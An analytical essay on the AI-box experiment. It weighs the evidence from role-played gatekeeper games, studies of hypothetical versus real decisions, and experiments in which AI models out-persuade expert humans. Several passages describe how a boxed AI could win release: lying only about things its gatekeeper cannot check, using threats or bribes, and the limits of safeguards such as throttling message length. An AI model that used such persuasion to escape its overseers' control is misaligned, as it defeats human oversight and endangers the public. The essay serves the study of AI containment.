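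The figure of 23,500 depends on the reports being honest. Suppose there is one chance in a hundred that the players staged the results, and that staged games would produce this record as readily as honest games with a 40% success rate. Someone who believes the rate is 1% can then explain the record as a hoax, and the ratio falls to about 100 to 1. That is still enough to settle the dispute for most people, but a small doubt about honesty has cut the ratio by more than 99%. Secrecy leaves room for this doubt, which weakens the evidence even if everybody told the truth.

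A different sceptic might agree that gatekeepers open the box 40% of the time in the game, but say they do so only because they know that no dangerous machine will get loose and that they risk at most some money. This sceptic also expects three releases in five games with a probability of about 0.23. The likelihood ratio between the two views is therefore 1 to 1, so the record is no reason to prefer either.

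The trials show that people, at least those like Yudkowsky's gatekeepers, can lose this game at a substantial rate. More games of the same kind would not help resolve the dispute about real boxes. Both views predict the same results when the box is imaginary, so even 200 releases in 500 games would leave the likelihood ratio at 1 to 1. Resolving that dispute requires research on how choices change when the stakes become real.

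### A trial that would give a usable bound

The organisers of a better trial would preregister it by publishing the players, the rules and the number of games before the first one starts, and would then report every result. From the start, Yudkowsky recommended that players announce the game and the stake on a public forum beforehand, and that a gatekeeper who gives in confirm it with a digitally signed message. But announcing games one at a time doesn't reveal how many others went unannounced, a problem that committing to a fixed series would solve.

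The organisers would have to recruit gatekeepers from the kind of people who might do the job, rather than rely on volunteers who want to test themselves. They could choose the AI players much more freely, since the dominance premise lets the box argument use the best human persuader available. But they must choose that person before the games. If a hundred players each had a one in ten chance of winning any game, we should expect one of them to win his first two and seem exceptionally skilled, even though he was no better than the rest.

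Gatekeepers should also lose something real by giving in. The simplest way is to pay each of them a sum that they keep only if the AI stays in the box, and to ensure that forfeited money doesn't go to a cause they support. Assigning large and small sums at random would separate the effect of money from that of different opponents. If 12 of 20 gatekeepers gave in with small sums and 4 of 20 with large ones, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in that direction only about 1% of the time.

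Readers of Datawitch's account have offered something close to this. One proposed to play gatekeeper for at least $10,000 against the AI player's $1,000, with a referee both sides accept. At those stakes, an AI player would profit on average if his chance of winning were above one in 11. At 15%, the lower end for Yudkowsky's record, he would gain about $650 per bet on average. Another reader declined to compete because he expected to lose. But someone who offers to risk $10,000 on his own refusal is hardly a typical gatekeeper, so even a long run of such bets would provide little evidence about recruited gatekeepers.

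Someone with no connection to either side should read every transcript. Alexei was a former opponent of the player whose game he checked. Besides looking for bribes and broken rules, the reader could record whether each gatekeeper gave in for a reason that would disappear if the box were real. Success rates don't show this, and it bears directly on the dispute that the existing games leave open.

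With 50 games run in this way, 20 releases would give an interval of about 26% to 55%, and no releases would give 0% to about 7%. Either result would be far more useful than what we have. In the forum thread that Byzantine Laser started, Arenamontanus said researchers were not rushing to run such a trial because many who worked on AI ethics had already convinced themselves, thought their time was better spent on other problems, and did not expect the publication to attract much attention.

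## Whether role-played decisions predict real ones

The transfer premise holds that a gatekeeper who releases an imaginary AI would decide in much the same way if the AI were real. This is a question of external validity, which is whether a result holds outside the setting in which researchers obtained it. If an office empties in four minutes during a fire drill, a real fire might empty it faster, because people dawdle during drills, or more slowly, because of the smoke. The drill is still informative because people would use the same stairs in a real fire.

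Let *r* be the chance that a human player would persuade a gatekeeper who is guarding something real, and let *h* still be his chance in the game. If *r*/*h* is 1, the lower bound from the games also applies to the real case. The games overstate the danger if the ratio is below 1 and understate it if the ratio is above 1. Nobody can measure this ratio without a real box, but researchers have compared hypothetical and real choices of other kinds.

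### Role-players as forecasters

Some of the best evidence for the transfer premise comes from forecasting research. Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, compared three ways of predicting how six real conflicts had ended, including a nurses' pay strike and a protest by artists who wanted government money. Everyone received a description of the conflict and a list of possible decisions. Some people chose the decision they thought most likely, and 21 game theorists, who study strategic choice mathematically, made their own predictions. The remaining participants, mostly university students, each took a role and acted out the conflict until they reached a decision or ran out of time. Green counted each group's decision as a forecast.

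The role-players were right 64% of the time, the game theorists 37% and the unaided judges 28%. Picking from the list at random would have been right 27% of the time, so reading about a conflict and thinking it over hardly helped.

Commentators suggested that game theory might suit other types of conflict better. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, therefore added three conflicts of the kinds game theorists had written about, including a dispute between Iraq and Syria over water from the Euphrates. Across eight conflicts, the role-players were right 62% of the time, and the game theorists and unaided judges 31% each. Role-play did best in all eight. However, the comparison left out the only earlier conflict in which the parties did not interact. That was also the only one where the game theorists had beaten the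 role-players, by 84% to 76%.

Green took the role-play results for several of these conflicts from earlier work by J. Scott Armstrong, who had already argued that role-playing forecasts such decisions better than other methods. The evidence would be stronger if an independent team repeated the comparison on new conflicts.

Even so, the findings are a problem for people who dismiss the AI-box games because they can't imagine giving in. Those people are relying on unaided judgement, which predicted decisions about as well as chance in Green's studies. Green and Armstrong also asked 77 people with an interest in conflicts how accurate each method would be. The median guess was 50% for game theorists and 40% for student role-players, so the respondents underestimated what people can learn by acting a situation out.

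The role-players had no real pay or contracts at stake, so a role-play can predict real decisions even when its players have little to lose. Armstrong adds in *Assessing Game Theory Role Playing and Unaided Judgment* (2002) that the method works best when two parties in conflict are responding to a large change. A laboratory with its first superintelligence would face such a change.

But Green's conflicts differ from the AI-box game in important ways. Both sides were people, with motives such as pay and status that a student can easily imagine. Most conflicts ended in a negotiated decision, often with room for compromise, while a gatekeeper must either open the box or keep it shut. Several people acted out each conflict together, whereas the gatekeeper is alone with someone who is trying to change his mind.

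The accuracy figures also don't measure how often people give in. Each real conflict happened only once, so if six role-play groups in ten reach the real decision, we can't infer that the real parties had a 60% chance of reaching it. Role-players also didn't consistently give in more than the real parties did. In the artists' protest, the government gave in to the artists' demands, but only 4 of the 14 role-play groups ended that way. Green's work therefore makes it more plausible that the games are informative about real boxes, but we can't determine from it whether *r* is higher or lower than *h*.

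### Saying yes when it costs nothing

Economists have studied hypothetical choices mostly by comparing what people say they would pay for something with what people actually pay. The difference between choices made with and without real stakes is called hypothetical bias. List and Gallet (2001) combined 29 experimental studies in *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?* and found that people overstated what they would pay by a factor of about three on average.

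Murphy, Allen and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, selected studies more strictly, keeping only those that measured real and hypothetical payments by the same method. In 83 comparisons from 28 studies, the average ratio of hypothetical to real payment was 2.60, but a few very large ratios (the highest was 25) pulled up the average, and the median was only 1.35. They also mention an experiment with pints of strawberries in which the hypothetical answers were consistent with what people paid when they could buy the fruit.

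Later reviews disagree about the size of the bias. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* draws on 87 studies and puts the overstatement at a factor of two. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* finds an average overstatement of 21%, with more for expensive products. Murphy and colleagues also found that the bias grows with the stated amount. They estimate that someone who says he would pay $10 really would, but someone who says $32.50 would pay about half that.

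The same bias appears when people answer yes or no, as a gatekeeper does, instead of naming a price. *External Validity of Contingent Valuation* notes that people say yes more often to a hypothetical purchase than to a real one, and that the gap narrows when researchers adjust for how certain people are of their answers. Organisers of AI-box games could similarly ask each gatekeeper who gives in how sure he is that he would have done so in a real laboratory.

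This research suggests that *r* is lower than *h*, because agreeing to open an imaginary box has almost no consequences for the gatekeeper. If the ratios for payments applied to releases, a 60% release rate in the game would fall to about 44% using Murphy and colleagues' median ratio and 23% using their average. The 15% at the low end of Yudkowsky's interval would fall to about 11% and 6%. These figures are only illustrations, because the studies compared sums of money, and the largest hypothetical sum in Murphy and colleagues' data was $301. Nobody knows whether the bias would keep growing as the stakes rose from there to a possible catastrophe.

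### When the temptation is real

In the payment studies, people tended to take an imaginary price too lightly, and a gatekeeper may do the same with an imaginary danger. But the riches and cures the AI offers him are also imaginary, and real ones might be much harder to refuse.

In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) tested how people respond to a real temptation. They gave each of 20 participants £20 to keep or spend on protecting a stranger from electric shocks. In each of 20 rounds, paying £1 stopped the shock and paying nothing allowed the strongest one. At the end, a random multiplier could turn the remaining money into as much as £200. The participants had met the stranger and felt a mild shock themselves, and they watched what they believed was live video of the stranger's hand.

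Another 26 people read a short description of the experiment and said what they would do. On average they said they would keep £1.53, whereas the participants with real money kept £12.52. Only 7% of the readers said they would keep any money, but every participant with real money kept some. The groups differed by about two standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment.

Unlike the payment studies, this result suggests that a gatekeeper who turns down an imaginary fortune might accept a real one. But the comparison is imperfect, because the participants profited from a stranger's brief pain at no risk to themselves, while somebody who releases a dangerous AI may also be risking his own life and his family's.

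FeldmanHall and colleagues then made the hypothetical version more vivid. Some people read a longer description, and others worked through all 20 rounds on a computer. In the most realistic version, 15 people met the stranger and felt the sample shock, but knew the money and the later shocks were imaginary. The more vivid the version, the more money people kept, and those 15 people kept about as much as the people with real money. With groups this small, a true difference of about £3 in either direction could easily have gone unnoticed, assuming individual choices varied about as much in both groups.

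*When piloting health services interventions, what predicts real world behaviours?*, a research review, finds that hypothetical behaviour tends to match real behaviour more closely when the consequences are real and when less is left to the imagination. The AI-box game leaves less to the imagination than a paragraph on a questionnaire, since the gatekeeper spends two hours or more talking with a real person. But he sees nobody get hurt, and nothing in the room reminds him of what a release would mean, so he has to imagine nearly all of the consequences.

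Bostyn et al. (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, tested a moral choice with no money involved by adapting the trolley problem, in which a person can save several people from a runaway trolley by diverting it towards one. Students had 20 seconds to decide whether to press a button that would redirect a painful shock from a cage of five mice to a cage holding one. No mouse received a shock, but the students didn't know this beforehand. Members of another group, who only read about the choice, were twice as likely to say they wouldn't press the button. The students who faced the cages had also answered hypothetical dilemmas one to two weeks earlier, and their answers did not predict whether they pressed the button.

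The Association for Psychological Science's *People Make Different Moral Choices in Imagined Versus Real-Life Situations* describes the students facing the real choice as more concerned with outcomes and less with absolute principles. A gatekeeper whose principle is never to open the box could therefore be more likely to give in if the AI argues that people are dying without its cures. But a concern with outcomes could equally make a gatekeeper refuse, if they think about what a hostile AI would do once it got out. The experiment therefore doesn't clearly show which way to adjust the bound.

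Colman, Gold and Pulford criticised the study in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, pointing out that it was not the first such comparison and that it had replaced human victims with mice and death with electric shocks. The study's first author later ran a version with human targets. In that experiment, *Beyond Hypotheticals* (Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues, 2024), participants chose between letting two people receive shocks and shocking a third instead. The version of the paper titled *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* reports that hypothetical answers did predict real choices moderately well. When participants faced the decision a second time, about a third of them switched, mostly to spread the pain more fairly. A gatekeeper who holds out in one session may likewise decide differently in another.

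### How well people predict their own resistance

Somebody who says he would just refuse is making a forecast, and people are often bad at forecasting choices like this. FeldmanHall and colleagues described their experiment to 88 people, and 74% expected participants to keep less money when the shocks were real than when they were hypothetical. Participants actually kept more when the shocks were real. *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, another study of trolley problems, suggests that this is because calm people misjudge how they will choose when they are worked up, probably without noticing the mistake.

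The most famous example is Stanley Milgram's *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963). An experimenter told each volunteer to give another man increasingly strong electric shocks, which were fake. Milgram described the procedure to 14 psychology students, and even the most pessimistic of them expected only 3% of people to continue to the strongest shock. Of the 40 volunteers, 26 (65%) did. Jerry Burger's partial replication in 2009 stopped people at 150 volts for ethical reasons. At that point, 70% were willing to go on, slightly fewer than in Milgram's comparable experiment.

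Critics of Milgram have asked whether his volunteers believed the shocks were real. Gina Perry and colleagues reanalysed his records in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (2020) and found that volunteers who thought the man was really in pain were more likely to stop. Some of those who obeyed may have done so because they suspected the shocks were fake. Sceptics make a similar argument about gatekeepers who open the box. Milgram's results show how badly people predict behaviour under pressure, but they also give a reason to think that *r* is lower than *h*.

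Brad Sagarin and colleagues studied overconfidence about persuasion more directly in *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability* (2002). Their participants tended to think that misleading advertisements worked better on other people than on themselves. Training to spot such advertisements protected them best after the researchers showed them they had just been fooled. This may help explain why McFadzean lost even though he knew Russell had lost, since the earlier defeat was not his own. A laboratory might do well to have each prospective gatekeeper lose a practice game first, although resisting an advertisement is much easier than resisting someone who can answer objections for hours.

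Poor self-prediction makes a gatekeeper's confidence in himself a weaker reason to reduce the lower bound, but it doesn't raise the bound. Such confidence is sometimes justified, as Alexei's win over Tuxedage shows.

### Whether imaginary stakes can replace real ones

The gatekeeper who lost Yudkowsky's third game had meant to be indifferent to the stakes, and one commenter objected that he hadn't taken the game seriously. The commenter argued that even if the gatekeeper had little to lose himself, he was playing someone guarding a dangerous AI, who should have cared enormously. Another reply was that high stakes in the game don't give the player high stakes in real life.

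The same discussion produced a cleverer defence of playing without a bet. Suppose the AI persuades the gatekeeper that releasing it would be best for the imaginary world. If he has bet money on refusing, he still has a reason to refuse that a real gatekeeper would lack. On this view, a game without a bet is the most realistic kind, provided the gatekeeper can truly imagine himself in the situation.

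This is a fair criticism of bets, because a bet rewards refusal whatever the AI argues and so imitates the fear of disaster poorly. But real gatekeepers might also have reasons to refuse that don't depend on the AI's arguments, such as keeping their jobs or staying out of prison, and a bet imitates those quite well. The few games played for larger sums can't show how much these reasons matter.

The defence also depends on the gatekeeper's ability to imagine the situation, and the experimental evidence on how well people can do this is mixed. FeldmanHall and colleagues' most realistic version suggests that people can behave much as they would in a real situation if the pretence is vivid enough. But the payment studies suggest that people's answers to a hypothetical question on a form often don't match what they would really do.

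Players also disagree about what counts as playing the gatekeeper honestly. One would-be gatekeeper planned to read everything the AI typed and mock it throughout. Another commenter replied that somebody who says no just to win is only pretending to role-play. The first answered that he wouldn't give the job to anyone who wasn't serious about keeping the AI in. Both have a point. If players treat stubbornness as bad manners, gatekeepers in the game will give in more often than gatekeepers whom a laboratory hired for being stubborn.

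Real danger should make gatekeepers more careful, and real offers should tempt them more. None of these experiments combined a real offer with a danger on anything like this scale, so we don't know which effect would be larger, or whether *r* is above or below *h*. Anyone who accepts a release rate of at least 15% in the game but expects a rate under 1% with a real box must believe that real stakes would cut the rate by a factor of more than 15. That is possible, but the effect would be far larger than the typical gap in the payment studies.

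## Experiments that pit AI against human persuaders

Researchers can't test a superintelligence in the AI player's role, but they can give current AI systems and skilled humans the same persuasive task and compare the results. If current systems already persuade people better than the best humans do, the dominance premise, that a superintelligence could do whatever the human player did at least as well, becomes much more plausible.

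*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models, the systems behind chatbots, were at least as persuasive as humans in some early studies and less persuasive in others, with much of the variation due to context. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) notes that most earlier studies also tested single written messages, often by people with little to gain from succeeding. Its own experiment used live text conversations, as the AI-box game does, and offered the human persuaders money for success. A larger project, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), did both as well.

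### Expert persuaders against AI

Hackenburg and colleagues, most of them at the University of Oxford or the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. The first three measured changes in opinion. Each listener rated a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 (disagree) to 100 (agree), discussed it by text with a persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again.

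The software paired listeners at random with a human persuader, an AI persuader, or, as a control, an AI that chatted about something non-political. A persuader's effect is how many points closer to the proposal its listeners ended up than the control group did. Nobody told the listeners whether their partner was a person. The AI persuaders, which included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, had instructions to persuade by providing information.

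The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey workers to world champions. The "selected laypeople" were the best performers in a four-round tournament that began with 1,154 people. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and they voted on which proposals everybody would argue for. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers. The ordinary laypeople could earn a £10 bonus, while persuaders in each of the other groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The selected laypeople and debaters also earned around £8 to £10 extra per conversation, depending on how well they did compared with AI.

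| Persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | £24 | 3 hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 7 days' notice of the proposals | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 8 hours of paid research and 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
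| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | £30 | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI beat every group by margins too large to be due to chance. Even against the debaters before coaching, AI's lead had a 95% interval of 3.1 to 6.1 points.

The coaching was unusually generous. Debaters could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the listener, and check what the AI would have written at any point in their place. They came back writing longer messages with more facts in them. Their effect rose by only about one point, which could easily be chance. (When the researchers compared each group only with the AI in its own experiment, AI's lead fell from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 after it. The 4.6 in the table comes from a different version of the statistical model.)

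One exceptional human player would be enough to set a high lower bound in the box argument, and group averages could hide such a person. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore estimated an effect for each of the 275 people in the first two experiments, and a second for those who returned after coaching. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, compared with an average of 13.9 for AI.

Their method pulls each person's estimate towards the group average. This is sensible when each person has held only about 8 to 25 conversations, but it makes a real outlier harder to spot. Without that adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were far enough above AI's average to pass a 5% significance test. Chance alone would produce about 16, so there is no sign of an exceptional persuader in the group. There could still be one elsewhere. Nobody was recruited for their record in AI-box experiments, and the debaters qualified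 by winning debates. The researchers suggest that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better.

Outsiders can check these results far better than Yudkowsky's games, because the data and analysis code are public. Readers can see how much the conversations swayed listeners, but they mostly can't see what was said, because a policy of the AI Security Institute keeps all but 24 of the transcripts private.

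### More words or better words

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether AI's lead came from throughput, the amount of text a persuader delivers in a given time, rather than from better arguments. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI systems produced 294 words in less than a second.

In the second experiment, the researchers limited some of the AI systems to human message length and speed, about 55 words arriving after about 92 seconds. The estimated difference between the limited AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The unlimited AI was 4.2 points ahead of the limited one.

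The limited AI and the coached debaters were not perfectly matched. Conversations with the AI lasted 6.4 turns on average, compared with 4.7 for the debaters, so it wrote roughly 350 words per conversation and they wrote roughly 280. Even with somewhat more room to argue, the AI was only as persuasive as they were.

The researchers think saying more is persuasive because it conveys more information. Using an automated fact-checker, they counted about 37 checkable claims per conversation from the unlimited AI and 12 from the limited one. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Listeners also rated the limited AI about 12 points lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned, but only 6 or 7 points lower on how understood they felt and how enjoyable it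 was to talk to.

The claims did not have to be true to persuade. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75% of the variation in persuasion, less than the total number of claims did. Listeners were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' feeling that their partner had lied or made things up.

This is good evidence that throughput has an effect, because the researchers limited it deliberately. There is weaker evidence that the number of claims is the cause, because limiting the AI changed length, speed and the number of claims all at once, and a correlation across 13 groups can't separate their effects.

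The debaters' own results are also hard to explain by the number of claims they made. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, a rise of 54%, which implies that they went from about 3 claims to fewer than 5. With coaching, they matched a limited AI that made 12 claims, so they seem to have been more persuasive per claim.

People who make the box argument usually assume that a superior mind would find better words that no human would think of. The AI systems in this experiment beat the coached debaters by writing more words, and they didn't find better ones when speed was equal.

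This doesn't undermine the dominance premise, because a draw with champion debaters at human speed still counts as doing at least as well, and AI did better at full speed. It gives weaker support to Finney's view that a superintelligence should be far better at this than people are, because the advantage from writing more is limited. The unlimited AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation, which would take 8 of the roughly 14 minutes to read at a typical speed of 240 words a minute. A faster writer could not even double that amount, because the listener has to read it and reply. Present systems therefore already have most of this advantage, and to be much more persuasive in a conversation of the same length, a superintelligence would need to choose its words better.

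Hackenburg and colleagues could not determine why making more claims persuades more people. One explanation they offer is that a longer list is more likely to include the argument a particular listener cares about. If that is right, present systems make up for not knowing the listener by trying many arguments, and a mind that could tell in advance which argument would work could leave out the others.

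Throughput, which put AI ahead in these experiments, also can't explain how Yudkowsky won the AI-box game, since he typed at human speed. AI systems may be equally good at whatever he did, but a comparison decided by the volume of facts doesn't show that they are.

People who design boxes could easily limit the length and speed of an AI's messages, which would remove its advantage in volume. But in this experiment, the AI kept about 70% of its persuasive effect under such a limit, so the limit would be a poor safeguard by itself.

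### Giving away real money

The fourth experiment measured persuasion with real money instead of a slider on a screen. Listeners received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children after talking with a persuader. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity from 2016 to 2023, so they knew the cause well. The AI was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had consistently been the most persuasive model in the earlier experiments. Its instructions were to explain what an individual donation achieves.

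Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per listener and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence (interval 11.3 to 18.1). The AI persuaded more people to give, and its donors also gave more.

The result matters for the box argument because real behaviour does not always follow opinion. AI kept its lead when listeners had to act, even though earlier research by some of the same people had found that conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to take political action. Listeners also rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven persuasive techniques the researchers asked about, including emotional appeals and moving from small commitments to larger ones. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people who feel convinced may give their partner high marks for everything.

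The sacrifice was still tiny, though. Most people have no strong reason to keep a pound they have just been given, and no participant had resolved beforehand to keep it.

### How long the effect lasts

In September 2026, the researchers contacted their listeners again. Among the 2,782 people who answered about the policy proposals, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. AI was still 1.5 points ahead. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision about a £1 bonus. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, but AI's lead in changing opinions remained when they checked whether differences in who dropped out could explain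 the results.

A boxed AI may not need its persuasion to last. If one gatekeeper can open the box during the conversation, it doesn't matter whether he would later change his mind back. Fading would help a laboratory only if the laboratory made people wait between being persuaded and acting. We can't tell from the follow-up how long that wait would need to be, because the shortest gap before the follow-up was over four months, and the effect could have faded overnight or over many weeks.

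The researchers also ask whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or let it build up. A gatekeeper who talks with the same AI every working day would be an extreme case of such repetition.

### Listeners with a reason to resist

The listeners in the policy experiments lost nothing by being misled, but a gatekeeper would lose something and would know that his conversation partner might be lying. The experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues, which Clark's newsletter described, is closer to the gatekeeper's position in this respect.

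The researchers recruited 1,242 Americans and assigned some to be quiz takers and others to be persuaders. Each quiz had ten questions with two possible answers. Some were trivia, some paired a real answer with an invented one, and some asked about events in the next two weeks, such as whether New York would be warmer. For each question, the software secretly assigned the persuader to argue for either the right or the wrong answer, and the two chatted for two or three minutes. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be a human or an AI and that the advice "may or may not be helpful."

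The most accurate quiz takers and the most successful human persuaders each won a £10 bonus, twice the basic fee for taking part. The AI persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. A fifth of the quiz takers worked alone as a comparison group.

Quiz takers who worked alone got 70% of the answers right. When a persuader argued for the right answer, accuracy rose to 78% with a human and 82% with Claude. When the persuader argued for a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 62% with a human and 55% with Claude, even though the quiz takers stood to lose money by being misled.

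Overall, quiz takers chose the answer their persuader wanted 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude and 59.9% when it was a human. Claude led by about 10 percentage points when arguing for wrong answers and by 3.5 when arguing for right ones. After the researchers removed the easiest questions, Claude's lead was still statistically significant for wrong answers but not for right ones.

In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, the model beat human persuaders only at deception. This comparison is weaker because it reused the humans from the first study instead of randomly assigning people to a human or AI persuader. These persuaders were also ordinary survey participants, without the skill or preparation of the debaters Hackenburg and colleagues later recruited.

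Claude's lead over the human persuaders began at about 13 points and shrank by roughly one point with each question, while the humans stayed level. The decline came mainly from the questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers had confidently stuck to a right answer against Claude's advice, they followed its later advice only 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. This drop removed nearly all of Claude's advantage over the human persuaders, who saw no similar drop.

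This is less encouraging than it looks for anyone who has to guard an AI for hours. The researchers chose at random when Claude had to lie, including on questions whose answers the quiz taker already knew. An AI trying to get out could tell the truth about everything its gatekeeper could check and lie only about something he couldn't, such as what it would do after its release.

Schoenegger and colleagues also provide some evidence on whether the same words persuade less when people think they come from a machine, which is the main difficulty for the dominance premise. About 91% of the people paired with Claude correctly guessed that it was an AI, and it still out-persuaded the humans. Roughly half of the people paired with a human wrongly believed they were talking to an AI, and they followed the advice about as often as those who guessed correctly. The comparison is small and the researchers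 did not assign these beliefs at random, so it can't rule out a modest difference. It gives no support to the idea that people discount whatever they think a machine wrote, at least for advice on quiz answers. People may respond differently to an AI that asks to be freed.

The two research teams disagree about why AI persuades. Schoenegger and colleagues found that part of Claude's advantage was associated with words expressing complete certainty, such as "absolutely" and "totally". In the larger experiments, AI used fewer such words than humans did, and adjusting for them didn't reduce its lead. Both teams' AI systems wrote far more than the humans, but in the quiz the amount of text did not clearly predict success once the researchers controlled for other features of the language. The evidence for an effect of throughput is stronger because Hackenburg and colleagues varied it directly,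 though only for opinions about policy.

### From an opinion to a decision to open the box

In both projects, AI was better than humans at changing what people think or choose in a short text conversation. The gatekeeper's situation differs because he has decided in advance to refuse, and the AI has to reverse that decision completely.

We can't infer from an average shift in opinion how often a gatekeeper would open the box. A mean effect of 13.9 points could come from everybody moving about 14 points, or from one person in seven moving the whole length of the scale while the others didn't move at all. In the first case, a gatekeeper who began at 5 out of 100 in favour of release would end up at 19 and keep the box shut. In the second, one gatekeeper in seven would open it.

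One result from the policy experiments comes closer to a reversal. Among listeners who at first opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders. That is a striking figure for a 15-minute conversation, but someone who starts just below the middle of the scale needs to move only slightly to cross it, and some would cross it if they simply rated the proposal again. The listeners were also free to change their opinion of the policy, and no one was relying on them to keep it.

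AI's lead over humans was also somewhat smaller with listeners who already knew more about the issue (5.4 points instead of 7.0). A gatekeeper who had studied the dangers of AI would presumably be one of these listeners, but the 1.6-point difference suggests that his knowledge would protect him only a little.

The quiz also lacks a prior commitment. Its participants had reason to resist bad advice and accept good advice, but they couldn't be sure which they were getting. Refusing all advice would have been a poor way to win the quiz, whereas a gatekeeper can win by refusing everything. A commenter on *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating* planned to do this. He would respond to any offer by admitting that it might be true and saying that he wouldn't let the AI out either way.

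This strategy is a problem for an AI that persuades by citing many facts. A listener who accepts 37 claims about immigration or housing will probably report a different opinion afterwards, because his opinion is supposed to depend on the facts. The commenter could accept all 37 and still refuse to let the AI out, because he has separated his decision from anything the AI might convince him of. To get out, the AI would have to persuade him to abandon his policy of refusing. Neither research project tested that, and people who succeed as AI players may be good at it.

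Other differences could make AI more dangerous in the box than in the experiments. It would have two hours or more instead of 14 minutes, and it could be instructed to win its release instead of to supply information. The experiments therefore set neither an upper nor a lower limit on its chances of getting out.

The direct test would be to have a language model play the boxed AI against human gatekeepers. A search found no such trial, although one may exist. Without that evidence, the claim that present AI systems would do better than human players at this game is an inference from other kinds of persuasion. The inference is fairly good, because AI outperformed human persuaders at changing opinions, donations and quiz answers, but even the human success rate at this game is very uncertain.

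Organisers of a preregistered trial in which humans play the AI could also test a language model by randomly assigning half the gatekeepers to it. They could limit the model to human typing speed in some games to see whether throughput matters there too. If humans got out in 20% of games and the model in 40%, about 80 gatekeepers in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At two hours a game, the trial would take 320 hours of conversation, compared with the roughly 4,000 hours that Hackenburg and colleagues collected.

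## How far persuasion could go beyond the best humans

If nothing could be more persuasive than the most persuasive human who has lived, the lower bound from the box argument would still hold, because a superintelligence could match that person in every conversation without getting tired. But the popular version, in which the machine gets out almost every time because it is so much better than any human, would lose its support. That version assumes persuasion can go beyond the best humans, and people disagree about how far.

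Part of the disagreement is about the word "superpersuasion". One forum commenter dismissed the idea for a year and a half because they pictured ordinary conversation that always ends in agreement. They changed their mind when a friend pointed out that blackmail, bribery and deception count too. Others reject the idea because they take it to mean the power to persuade anyone of anything. A more useful definition is persuasive ability well beyond that of the best humans. A boxed AI can use threats, bribes and lies as well as arguments, since all of them can be conveyed in text.

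### Reasons to expect a lot of room

The blogger nostalgebraist doubted that anyone could found cults better than history's best cult leaders. An AI might become another L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, but nostalgebraist was sceptical of a "super-Hubbard" who could win over everybody, including people who aren't drawn to cults. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied that the burden of proof lies with anyone who claims that a quantity cannot go beyond the most extreme value yet seen. Socrates might have supposed that nothing gets colder than about 4°C, because Athens rarely gets colder than that. Physicists found by experiment and theory that the real limit, absolute zero, is about 277 degrees lower.

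Alexander also thought the human record for persuasion was higher than Hubbard's. He ranked Hitler, who joined a party of 55 members and came to rule Germany, above Hubbard. He ranked Muhammad, a merchant who began by converting his own family and ruled Arabia when he died, above Hitler. He was ranking their skill at building movements, not their morals. People stop calling a leader a cult leader once he succeeds on that scale, so a list of cult leaders leaves out the most successful persuaders.

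The comparison with temperature is a good reason not to assume that the best human persuaders have reached a ceiling, but it can't show that much greater skill is possible. In noughts and crosses, a careful child can play perfectly, and a superintelligence could only draw with her. Alexander's examples may also exaggerate how much people differ in one-to-one skill, because movements compound. Suppose a movement starts with 55 people and each wave of recruits brings in the next. If every ten recruits bring in eleven, the fiftieth wave has more than 6,000 people. If they bring in nine, the movement has died out by then. A small difference in skill can therefore decide whether someone becomes a prophet or is dismissed as a crank, but it would matter much less to an AI trying to persuade a single gatekeeper.

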